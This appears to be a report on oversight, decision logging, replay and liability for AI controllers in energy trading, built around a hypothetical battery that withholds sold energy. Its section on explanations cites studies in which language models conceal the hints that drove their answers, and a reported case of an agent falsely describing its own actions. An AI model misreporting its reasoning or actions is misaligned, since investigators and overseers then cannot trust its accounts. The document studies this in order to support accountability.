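Rules on human oversight assume that someone can recognise a bad decision and stop it before it does harm. A trader overseeing fifty batteries in Australia's five-minute market may see a new bid every six seconds on average. Nobody can weigh a price forecast in six seconds, so the trader has to supervise without approving each bid.

### Four modes of oversight

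Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four ways to divide decisions between people and AI in critical infrastructure:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI cannot act until a person approves.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it or take over.
- **Human-in-command:** people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the AI acts within them.
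- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI acts without routine human involvement, inside safety constraints that people built in beforehand.

Sharma and Pursiainen reserve human-in-command mainly for crises and strategic decisions. But their definition also fits ordinary battery trading, where traders set price ranges and risk limits and software produces the bids. People then have to review the results to learn whether a limit was wrong. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a similar arrangement that railway operators are exploring. Software reschedules delayed trains by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority.

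The modes can coexist in one company, and the time available largely determines which of them is realistic. Sharma and Pursiainen name the balancing of loads within milliseconds as a task for which people are too slow, and want a person to approve the steps that restore service after an outage. The same reasoning extends to other energy tasks:

| Time available | Energy task | What a person can realistically do |
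|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection that disconnects a faulty line | Choose and test the settings beforehand |
| Seconds | Frequency control | Set limits, watch for repeated errors and switch the system off |
| Minutes | Dispatch and rebidding | Stop an occasional bad decision, and approve only rare, large ones |
| Hours | Day-ahead bids and planned switching | Approve each plan |

A person has less time to decide than the time left before harm occurs. Mussi and colleagues use the term *Last Time To Decide* for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in ten minutes, and getting a battery to relieve it takes four. The operator has six minutes to decide. If the operator needs eight minutes to understand the problem, the alarm came too late to prevent the disconnection.

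Deciding earlier gives people more time but less information. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports this trade-off from two sessions with operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. A day ahead, the operators could compare several plans but did not know which lines would be overloaded; by the time they knew, they had to act at once. Similarly, a trader who approves a battery's schedule the day before may not know about a shortage that will make it a bad schedule.

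### Experiments with grid operators

Few researchers have tested how well working grid operators supervise automation. In 2016, before AI control, Sandia National Laboratories tested six operators from a Vermont utility as they restored power after simulated outages. In three of the five scenarios, software located the fault and proposed a plan for rerouting power, which the operator could accept or reject.

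The operators mostly distrusted the software. They usually looked at the plan but did the switching themselves, using it only as a guide. One operator, however, followed a plan that was obviously wrong. Because of a software error, the screen showed a plan for another scenario, with switches nowhere near the outage, and the operator took several minutes to notice.

The automated plans did not clearly speed up restoration. The slowest operator was highly experienced, knew that part of the grid well, and made sure to understand every suggestion before acting. The fastest was a novice. With only six operators, all new to the software, these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest a problem for employers. Checking takes time, so a utility that judges operators by how quickly they restore power gives them a reason not to check.

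Software that advises a supervisor can also add to the supervisor's work. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked an engineer with control-room experience to fix simulated grid problems with and without advice from a neural network. The engineer often disregarded the advice, was no faster with it, and showed slightly more mental strain, judging by heart rate. The program identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names, and it recommended steps that departed from normal procedure. One participant can't represent all operators, but these faults would make any supervisor's job harder.

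The most encouraging European results come from TenneT's control room. Its GridOptions tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to prevent overloaded lines. It shows several options with evidence for and against each, so operators have to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one answer. In the EU-funded AI4REALNET project, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025).

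Each operator worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, nobody failed, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was lower, at 69 out of 100. Three operators who went on to longer tasks reported almost no workload.

However, the test included no bad recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. It showed that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. The operators were also under no time pressure, and they made every decision themselves, which is a different job from supervising a controller that has already acted.

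Later trials may fill this gap. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, AI4REALNET has drawn up 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, along with programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks.

### Misplaced trust and too many alarms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A trading desk can accidentally add that extra effort if a trader can let a bid through with one click but has to fill in a form to stop it.

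Experts seem less prone to automation bias than the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine paid members of the public to judge things they knew little about, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. This is reassuring for a control room staffed by experienced operators, though Sandia's experiment suggests that experience doesn't fully protect them.

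Good advice can still leave a person less aware of the situation. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated chemical plant. The group with AI advice reacted faster, set the controls more accurately and felt less burdened, but it was no better at recovering the plant and scored lower on overall performance and situational awareness. The abstract says that awareness improved, which contradicts the paper's comparison of the two groups.

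In the hardest scenario, the reactor's cooling failed and one alarm followed another. Participants with AI support found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the advice precisely. Operators have to read the advice on top of everything else, and it may arrive when they have no attention left for it.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same kind of simulated plant with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They found that a plant's ordinary logs, which record things like reaction times and silenced alarms, can help predict whether an operator will handle an alarm correctly. An employer could use such data to send help before an overloaded supervisor makes a mistake. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the AI could take over when it predicts that the person will fail. It would then be hard to hold the supervisor responsible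 for what follows.

Students in a simulator are a poor substitute for professionals, and the best evidence from professionals is more encouraging. An influential theory predicts that the more work automation does, the worse people perform when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find this effect. But nuclear crews train constantly for failures, work in teams and follow detailed procedures, and a lone trader on a night shift has few of these advantages.

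### Losing the skill to take over

People get worse at operating a system by hand when they rarely do it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes *out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity*, in which operators lose their manual skills and their awareness of the current situation. They may not notice either loss until the automation breaks down and they have to take over.

The problem is worse because automation usually leaves people with the hardest cases. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) points out that operators need more skill once systems are automated, and lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the greatest dangers for control rooms. Today's operators know their part of the grid well because they have run it. Someone hired after the AI takes over may never gain that knowledge.

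Regular practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill, but it costs money. If a trader bids by hand one day a month and earns €3,000 less each time than the controller would have, the practice costs the owner €36,000 a year. An owner that skips the practice to save this money, but still names the trader as its safeguard, is relying on a skill it has chosen not to maintain.

### The moral crumple zone

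When supervision of an automated system fails, the supervisor often gets the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. The supervisor takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators had acted wrongly, but it also criticised their training, procedures and the design of the control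 room.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

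Htin argues that laws requiring human oversight can make this worse by turning the supervisor into a "liability sponge". People lose concentration when they watch a system that nearly always works, so they can't reliably catch its rare failures. A law that requires them to do so puts them at fault whenever they miss one.

The argument is persuasive about attention, but it can excuse too much. Streaming a show at the wheel is more than a lapse of concentration, because the driver could have chosen not to do it. American accident investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Holding both the driver and Uber responsible is fairer than blaming only one.

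In energy, the term "liability sponge" is also misleading about who pays. If a night-shift trader fails to stop the controller from keeping the 80 MWh, the company pays the €48,000 imbalance charge, though the trader may lose their job or reputation. The greater danger is that the company treats the trader's mistake as the whole explanation and never examines the penalty weight or the missing cap.

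### What a supervisor needs

Htin concludes that a company must make human oversight possible. It is reasonable to hold a supervisor accountable for failing to stop a decision if they had enough time, the right information, the authority to act and a safe fallback. If any of these is missing, the responsibility belongs mainly with whoever designed the job.

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. Sandia's operator took several minutes just to notice that a plan was for the wrong place. In a five-minute market, the harm from such a mistake would already have begun by then.

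The trader needs more **information** than a screen showing that the battery is idle. The screen should also show how much energy the controller has sold, how much of that it is set to withhold, and its price forecast. FirstEnergy's operators had time and authority in August 2003 but lacked the information they needed.

**Authority** to stop the controller includes protection for traders who use it and turn out to be wrong. A mistaken stop costs the company money, and everyone can see how much, while a trader who lets a bad decision through can blame the software. Traders will learn not to intervene unless the company accepts some unnecessary stops.

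Delivering energy that has already been sold is a safe fallback for a battery, so the stop button should make the battery do that instead of switching it off.

Htin also wants operators to practise with systems that give wrong answers, and recommends some deliberate friction, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Such friction suits day-ahead plans, where a few minutes' delay does no harm, but not rebids. For faster decisions, an owner could occasionally plant a wrong recommendation in a training simulator and count how many of its traders catch it. The results would be better evidence of supervision than a job description that mentions oversight.

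### Supervision by operating envelope

When decisions come too fast for anyone to check, supervision depends mostly on the operating envelope. For the 100 MW / 200 MWh battery, it might contain these limits, with invented figures:

| Limit | Example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Power | At most 90 MW in either direction | Protects the equipment and keeps some capacity free |
| Price | Never buy above €300/MWh | Prevents expensive purchases based on a bad forecast |
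| Loss | At most €20,000 an hour and €50,000 a day | Limits the damage to the owner |
| Rate of change | At most 20 MW per minute | Prevents sudden swings that disturb the grid |
| Undelivered energy | At most 10 MWh an hour | Limits the damage to everyone else |

Ordinary software outside the learned controller should enforce these limits.

The envelope also needs triggers that return control to the operator before the system reaches a limit. Useful triggers include missing data, several badly wrong forecasts in a row, and conditions unlike those in training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed assistant for grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. In the design by Koster and colleagues, the system keeps testing an approved plan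 against new forecasts and alerts the operator when the plan's limits no longer hold. Neither feature helps if the controller assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

A sudden price spike can trigger the same alarm at fifty batteries at once and hand control of all of them to one trader. A company can easily miss this weakness if it tests handover one battery at a time. Each battery therefore needs a fallback that works even if nobody answers. The alarm should show what the battery is already doing, so the trader can decide whether to change it.

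Triggers that are set too tightly produce too many alarms. If each of the fifty batteries raised one an hour, the trader would receive 1,200 a day and would soon silence most of them.

### A €20,000 limit on the battery

The effect of an hourly loss limit in the battery case depends on what the software knows during the hour. Suppose it can see the imbalance price of €600/MWh as the hour goes on. By delivering nothing, the battery loses:

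- imbalance charge: 80 MWh ÷ 60 × €600/MWh = €800 per minute
- income from the sale: €7,200 ÷ 60 = €120 per minute
- net loss: €680 per minute

The loss reaches €20,000 after about 29 minutes. If the fallback then makes the battery deliver at 80 MW for the rest of the hour, the battery supplies about 41 MWh and withholds about 39 MWh. The loss for the hour is then about €16,300 instead of €40,800, because the battery earns income again after the limit takes effect. If the fallback switches the battery off instead, the loss is still €40,800.

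In markets that publish the imbalance price only after the hour, the limit would come too late. The owner could apply it to the *expected* loss instead, but the limit would then depend on the controller's forecast. If the controller expected an imbalance price of €100, withholding everything would appear to cost only 80 × €100 − €7,200 = €800, and the limit would never take effect.

A more cautious version assumes a bad price in advance. With an assumed price of €1,000/MWh, the most the controller could withhold is:

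(€20,000 + €7,200) ÷ €1,000/MWh = 27.2 MWh

At the actual price of €600, the loss would then have been €9,120. This version doesn't need a good forecast, but someone has to choose the assumed price and defend that choice if the actual price is worse.

Even a perfectly timed loss limit counts only the owner's losses. In the version that acts after 29 minutes, the grid has already been 80 MW short for almost half an hour. The grid operator may have disconnected the factory by then, but the limit does not count the factory's €500,000 loss or the higher prices that other buyers pay.

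The loss limit can also stop a profitable trade, because it does not account for the value of the stored energy. If the battery could have sold the 80 MWh later for €700/MWh, keeping all of it would have netted €56,000 − €40,800 = €15,200, compared with €7,200 for delivering on time. Interrupting that trade would have been worse for the owner but still right for the grid.

The cap on undelivered energy deals with both problems more directly. If the controller could withhold only 10 MWh, the owner would have ended the hour with €7,200 − €6,000 = €1,200. The grid would have received 70 of the 80 MWh, regardless of the price or the controller's forecast.

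Limiting each battery separately doesn't limit their combined effect on the market. At €600/MWh, fifty batteries could each withhold 45 MWh and lose €19,800, just inside their individual limits, while together withholding 2,250 MWh. Only the vendor, the grid operator or a regulator could see that total.

A limit on the whole company's losses can miss even more. If the battery's owner also owned the gas plant from the earlier example, the company would have made €139,200 that hour by withholding the energy, so the limit would not have been triggered.

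## What records are needed to reconstruct a decision?

An investigation into why the battery kept its 80 MWh may start weeks later, after the imbalance bill arrives. By then, an adaptive controller may have retrained itself twenty times. The meter readings show that the battery delivered nothing, but not whether the controller forecast a better price, received a wrong measurement or had no limit to prevent this, and a different company may be responsible in each case.

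To find out, the investigator needs a *decision record*, which stores the inputs, model version, limits, output and any human intervention for one decision. Legal duties to keep logs, where they apply, mostly leave the details open. The investigator's questions are a better guide to what the record should contain. The entries in the last column are invented:

| Question | What to store | The battery's evening |
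|---|---|---|
| What did the system see? | Every input, with its source, arrival time and quality mark | Forecasts of €100/MWh for the imbalance price and €300/MWh for a later sale |
| Which model acted? | Versions of the model and software, and any random seed | The version trained the night before |
| Under which limits? | The operating envelope, objective function and penalty weights in force | No cap on undelivered energy |
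| What alternatives did it score? | The main rejected options and their scores | Deliver: €7,200. Keep: €23,200 |
| What happened next? | The command and the measured response | Command to hold, output of 0 MW |
| Who could have intervened? | The person on duty, the alarms on screen, and any override with its time | One trader, no alarm |

The score for keeping the energy follows from the two forecasts: €7,200 − 80 × €100 + 80 × €300 = €23,200. With this record, an investigator can see within minutes that the controller made a sensible choice based on a bad forecast.

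The time each piece of information arrived matters because a shortage warning that reached the controller after its decision could not have influenced that decision. The equipment's measured response also matters, because equipment does not always carry out commands. At Three Mile Island, the operators could see the command sent to the valve but not the valve's position.

Some learned controllers turn the state directly into a charging rate without comparing options, so they have no scores to store. The vendor can calculate scores afterwards, but it should label them as later estimates.

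In *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues propose a similar record for AI that steers drilling for oil, gas and geothermal energy. For every control cycle, the record would include the inputs, the chosen action, up to three rejected alternatives, the AI's confidence in each, an estimate of the risk, and any human override with its delay. It leaves out the model version and the limits in force, which an investigator would need to rerun the decision.

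The record also needs a link to earlier human decisions, such as who set the penalty weight, who approved the model and which tests it passed. Volkova and colleagues look for accountability risks in planning and training as well as in operation. These earlier decisions rarely change, so the company can store them once for each version.

### Running the decision again

With a complete record, an investigator can repeat the decision, a method known as *replay*:

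1. Restore the exact model version, its software and its settings.
2. Load the inputs as the controller received them, including late, missing and wrong values, and anything it had kept in memory.
3. Run the decision unchanged and compare the result with the record. If they differ, something is missing and any further test is unreliable.
4. Change one input or limit, keep everything else the same, and run the decision again.

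The last step is a *counterfactual test*, which shows whether the outcome depended on the thing that changed. For the battery, the results might look like this:

| Change | Result | Whose work to examine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps 80 MWh | Nobody's yet, but the record is good enough to use |
| Imbalance price forecast of €600 instead of €100 | Delivers 80 MWh | The forecaster's |
| Cap of 10 MWh on undelivered energy | Delivers 70 MWh | The owner's and the vendor's |
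| Model version from a week earlier | Delivers 80 MWh | The vendor's |

Each of the three changes would have avoided most or all of the shortfall, so each company can truthfully blame another. Replaying the decision shows what made a difference, but accountability depends on who had a duty to do better. If nobody could have made a better forecast with that day's data, the missing cap and the untested update deserve more attention.

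The changed inputs also have to make sense together. An imbalance price of €600 normally comes with other signs of a shortage. If the investigator changes only the price, the resulting combination of inputs may never have appeared in the controller's training, and its response may be uninformative. Using all the inputs from a real shortage avoids this problem but doesn't show which input mattered, so a careful investigator would run both tests.

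### How Australia's market operator corrects its prices

Grid operators already use replay to correct prices, although the software is ordinary optimisation. In Australia, a program checks the prices from the dispatch engine, the software that the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses to select which offers to accept. The program flags an interval for review if a regional price and the flow of power between regions both change sharply. According to AEMO's *Automated Procedures for Identifying Intervals Subject to Review*, AEMO then has 30 minutes to reject the prices, and may do so only if an input was manifestly incorrect. It replaces rejected prices with those from the last interval not under review, but the original prices stand if it does not decide in time.

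On 10 August 2022, the fault was in the dispatch engine itself. AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine* (2022) reports that the company installed an update at 11.30 am meant only to prevent slow calculations. Some of the engine's formulas combine several components, and the new version calculated the first component but replaced the others with default values. In one formula, a component that is normally close to zero became 1,100, which the formula then multiplied by four. The engine bought almost five times the usual amount of four kinds of reserve, and their prices reached the cap of AU$15,500.

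The automatic check did not flag these intervals because a change in reserve prices alone does not trigger it. Staff needed about 40 minutes to trace the problem to the software. AEMO had classed the update as one that would not affect results, so few people there knew about it. Displaying a record of the running software version in the control room might have avoided much of the delay.

AEMO went back to the old software version and used it to rerun all 13 affected intervals with the original inputs. Since only the software differed, the comparison isolated the effect of the error. In South Australia, the energy price for the interval ending at 11.50 am fell from AU$5,140 to AU$468 per MWh. AEMO estimated that the additional reserves and energy would have cost about AU$200 million.

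The rerun then became evidence in a compensation case. The Dispute Resolution Panel's *Application for compensation in relation to the scheduling error* (2023) awarded ten companies a total of AU$228,286.84. Leaving out two technical adjustments, the calculation for each generating unit and interval was:

compensation = (output in the rerun − output actually ordered) × (corrected price − running cost)

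Only positive results counted. A Queensland generator withdrew its claim after the panel noticed that the error had helped the generator overall. Prices had been negative in 8 of the 13 intervals, so producing less had saved it money. The panel left open whether later cases should also deduct what a company gained when the error made it produce too much.

The method has limits that would matter more for a battery. Several generators had changed their bids in response to the false prices, and AEMO acknowledges that the rerun did not reverse those changes. The calculation also treated each interval separately for nine of the ten companies. That is a rough simplification for a battery, because energy it doesn't sell at 11.35 is still available at 11.40. A replay of the battery's evening would have to track the stored energy from one decision to the next, and it still could not show how competitors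 would have responded.

### What can defeat a replay

AEMO could repeat its calculations because it had kept the old software and the original inputs. An owner can do the same with a frozen controller, but several things can make this difficult.

Continual learning is the most obvious obstacle to reconstructing a decision. If a controller retrains every night and each version overwrites the last, the model that made the decision no longer exists by the next morning. Testing the current version instead could make a bad controller look good, because that version may have learned from the loss under investigation.

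**Randomness** can make the same model act differently on the same inputs. Some policies choose partly at random, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Storing the random seed lets an investigator reproduce the random choices, but not always the arithmetic. Without the seed, an investigator can rerun the decision 1,000 times. If the controller keeps the energy in 970 runs, the decision was typical of that model. If it does so in only 30, either the decision was rare for that model or the owner has restored the wrong version.

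**Missing or wrong measurements** must be recorded as they were when the software made its decision, with any corrections stored separately. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report MII Event 09 March 2017* describes a malfunction that wrongly marked many measurements as good quality, so the dispatch engine used them. A replay with corrected data would produce a decision that the software never made.

**Vendor secrecy** is a problem because a replay requires the model itself. Hnatushenko and colleagues want regulators to be able to inspect decision logs, with no exception for trade secrets. They argue that this is reasonable because the logs do not contain the model's internal weights. Without the weights, however, the logs are not enough for a replay. The vendor could run the model in front of an independent expert, or deposit a copy of each version with a third party. An owner should put one of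 these arrangements in the contract, because after a large loss the vendor may be its opponent in court.

An agent may use an **externally hosted model**, which another company runs on its own servers and can change or withdraw at any time. The owner and the vendor may have no control over this. The owner can store every request and answer but may be unable to reproduce the answers later. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that even if the model stays the same, the result depends on data, configurations and policies.

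A system from Picault and Goubet at the French grid operator RTE can export an agent's grid study as an ordinary Python script, so an engineer can repeat the simulation without the language model. The script reproduces what the agent did but does not record why it chose those steps. Picault and Goubet still count audit logs and reproducibility among what designers must build in before such agents are ready for operational use.

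### How much space the records need

Storing every decision sounds expensive, but for a battery it is not. If a controller makes one decision every 4 seconds and each record takes 10 kilobytes (kB):

- decisions per day: 86,400 seconds ÷ 4 = 21,600
- decisions per year: 21,600 × 365 ≈ 7.9 million
- storage per year: 7.9 million × 10 kB ≈ 79 gigabytes (GB)

A laptop can hold that, and one large hard disk can hold a year of records from fifty batteries, about 4,000 GB. Ten kilobytes is also a high estimate, since the 39 numbers that the Houston controller received would take up about 0.3 kB.

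Saving the models adds little to storage needs if they change once a day. A 50-megabyte (MB) model saved every night needs about 18 GB a year. If the model changed after every decision, saving a full copy each time would take more than 1,000 GB a day. The vendor could instead save one copy a night, along with the data and random seeds behind each later change, and recalculate any version in between.

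For drilling, by contrast, Hnatushenko and colleagues expect that storing every 200-millisecond cycle over several weeks would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Thirty days contain about 13 million such cycles, so even one petabyte would mean about 77 MB per record. That might be realistic for raw recordings from many fast sensors, but 10 kB records would total only 130 GB.

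One proposal is to save space by keeping only the last 60 seconds of records and storing them permanently if something unusual happens, such as a pressure spike, a human override or a drop in the AI's confidence. This suits a blowout, which people notice immediately, but not a trading loss. On the evening of the battery's loss, the equipment worked normally, the controller's confidence may have stayed high, and nobody intervened. The record of the decision would have been deleted a minute later, long before the bill arrived. Storage is cheap, so a battery owner should keep every record.

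### When logging slows the controller

The time that logging takes can be a harder problem than the storage it needs. Hnatushenko and colleagues relate an operator's legal risk to the share of each decision's available time that logging uses. Suppose a drilling controller has 200 milliseconds for each decision and needs 150 of them to calculate the next action. That leaves 50 milliseconds for logging, so if logging takes 60, every action is late. If the law requires complete logs, the operator must then either break the law or run a controller that may react too slowly to prevent an accident.

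Hnatushenko and colleagues have not yet measured how much logging slows a real drilling system. For a battery that decides every 4 seconds, a 60-millisecond delay is 1.5% of the time available, so its owner could hardly blame missing records on the need for speed. Logging does conflict with speed in equipment that has to react within milliseconds.

Engineers can often avoid the delay by having the controller copy each record into fast memory and a separate program write it from there to disk. A power failure can then erase the last few seconds of records, which may be the ones an investigator needs, so the logging system needs its own backup power.

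### Can an explanation serve as evidence?

Many AI systems can also produce an explanation, in words or as a chart of the inputs that supposedly mattered most. A judge will find this easier to read than thousands of records, but it may not match what the model did. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what the model did.

A replay can show which inputs changed a decision even if the AI system can't explain itself, so Hnatushenko and colleagues go too far when they argue that reconstruction after an incident is impossible without an explanation from the system. They argue more convincingly that an operator may have to show that a decision was reasonable, and that a bare list of numbers may not do that.

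A common way to explain a learned controller's action is a *saliency map*, which highlights the inputs that seem to have influenced it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers used these maps for controllers that play video games, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then tested some of the explanations by changing the game scene and checking whether the controller responded as the explanation implied. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding possible explanations but do not establish them. The same test works for controllers that use grid data instead of game images.

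Another approach is to imitate the controller with a simpler model that people can read. Hnatushenko and colleagues suggest this as one way for an independent auditor to examine a drilling AI at least every six months. The imitation may fail in rare situations, however. A simple model that matches the battery controller in 99% of its decisions still differs in 216 a day, and those could come mostly during shortages, when the auditor most needs the model to be accurate.

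Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which makes their explanations especially persuasive. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested these explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

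Later models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, but not well enough for an investigator to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints to the answer into the questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the results may not apply to current ones, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had given a false account of its own actions.

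An investigator should therefore treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test. Suppose an agent wrote that it kept the 80 MWh to sell at €300 later. The investigator can replay the decision with a later price of €90. At that price, keeping the energy is worth €7,200 − €8,000 + €7,200 = €6,400, which is less than the €7,200 from delivering it. If the agent now delivers the energy, the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and if the agent still keeps the energy, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

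The record of what an agent did should also come from separate software that the agent cannot change. Otherwise, the investigator may be checking the agent's account against a log the agent wrote.

### What utilities can reconstruct today

There is little public evidence on how many energy companies keep records of this quality. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's opinion, not a survey finding.

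On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). It ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses by 16 November. They must also disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). Utilities will have to report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

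The order defines AI to include software that only makes predictions or recommendations. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, a lack of transparency and what it calls "functional brittleness". The uses Consolidated Edison described to Utility Dive were customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems, none of which involves trading or dispatch.

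A regulator needs an inventory first, because it can't ask for the records of a system it doesn't know about. But a utility could list every AI system it owns and still be unable to say which version of a model acted on a particular evening. Because the order covers utilities, an independent battery owner like the one in the example would probably not have to file anything. The commission could learn more by picking one past decision made by a system in each utility's inventory and asking the utility to replay it.

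## Which new ways of assigning responsibility have been proposed?

Even if a replay shows that a missing cap led to the factory's €500,000 loss, the factory might still not be compensated. Several proposals would change who is responsible for such a loss. The table compares them by whether the victim is compensated, whether the company best able to prevent the harm has a reason to do so, whether the rule works for an AI that keeps learning, and how much the rule costs.

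| Proposal | Victim paid? | Reason to prevent harm? | Works for adaptive AI? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the company in control | Yes, if it caused the harm and can pay | Strong for that company, weaker for its vendor | Yes | Insurance, some lost investment |
| Duties divided by role | Only after the companies have argued | Each company has reason to do its own job | Only if someone keeps the certified limits current | Audits and disputes |
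| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Yes, up to a limit | Weak unless the price follows the risk | Yes, if insurers can price it | Premiums or a levy |
| Approval in advance, with named managers | No | Strong for the managers | Yes, within the approved plan | Testing and staff |
| Legal personhood for AI | Only from money that people set aside | Weak | Yes | Companies could hide behind the AI |

### Strict liability for the company in control

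Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends this for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The victim would claim from a single company, the one that controls the system and profits from its use. Only *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event, would excuse that company. It could insure itself, sue others in the supply chain, and pass the cost on through its prices.

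The European Parliament asked for a similar law in 2020, with compulsory insurance. The law would have held liable every company that controlled part of the risk, and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. Everyone harmed in the same event would have shared one cap, so if a failure had caused €5 million in property damage, each owner would have received 20% of their loss. Bertolini rejects caps because the same figure can be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for trading software.

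Economists have a different argument for strict liability, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980. The harm a company causes depends on how careful it is and also on how often it does the risky thing. Courts that judge negligence look mostly at care. Suppose the battery's owner earns an average of €300 an evening by letting the controller withhold energy it has sold. Each evening carries a 0.2% chance of causing a €500,000 outage loss, an expected harm of €1,000. Testing the controller on past shortages costs €50 an evening and lowers the expected harm to €400. If the factory could recover its whole loss, the owner's expected result would be:

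| Owner's choice | Liable only if careless | Strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold without testing | €300 − €1,000 = −€700 | €300 − €1,000 = −€700 |
| Withhold with testing | €300 − €50 = €250 | €300 − €50 − €400 = −€150 |
| Never withhold | €0 | €0 |

Under a negligence rule, the owner tests the controller and then withholds energy every evening, even though this costs the factory more than the owner gains. Strict liability leads the owner to stop withholding energy or to look for a better precaution than a court would have thought to require.

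Bertolini does not rely on this argument, having found no evidence that product liability has led manufacturers to invest more in safety. Bertolini credits reputation and safety regulation instead. But reputation offers little protection here, because the factory may never learn which battery failed to deliver.

Strict liability suits adaptive controllers because a court doesn't have to decide whether an update was careless. But a controller that only trades energy is probably not high-risk, so the rule in the study would not cover it. Even if it did, the factory would have to prove that this battery's missing energy caused its outage. Making one company responsible for each AI system settles whether the vendor or the owner is liable, but if ten batteries with different owners all failed to deliver, the owners could still dispute which of them was responsible. Bertolini wants no limit on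 the kinds of damage that count, but German and English courts have for decades refused to compensate lost production, so a legislature that meant to include it would have to say so clearly.

### Who might not invest, and who could not pay

Many politicians fear that stricter liability would drive investment away. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have kept the fault requirement, yet the Polish MEP Kosma Złotowski called for rejecting the proposal as harmful to business in a draft opinion, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Bertolini argues that differing national rules also deter investment, because companies cannot predict what they will owe.

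The objection has some merit for batteries. A battery that discharges in the evening lowers the price for every buyer, but its owner receives only part of that benefit. If the owner still had to pay for all the harm, investors might build too few batteries.

Strict liability also fails if the company can't pay for the harm it causes. Energy investors often put each project in a separate company. If that company can pay at most €2 million and its controller causes €50 million of harm, the victims recover 4% of their losses. The company also has no financial reason to prevent the other €48 million of harm.

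Liability can also encourage secrecy, since a company that fears large claims has a reason to hide its failures. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that in November 2026 President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure. Strict liability may reduce one reason for secrecy, because the company owes the same amount whether or not a record shows a careless update. The company might still hide a record that shows its battery caused the outage.

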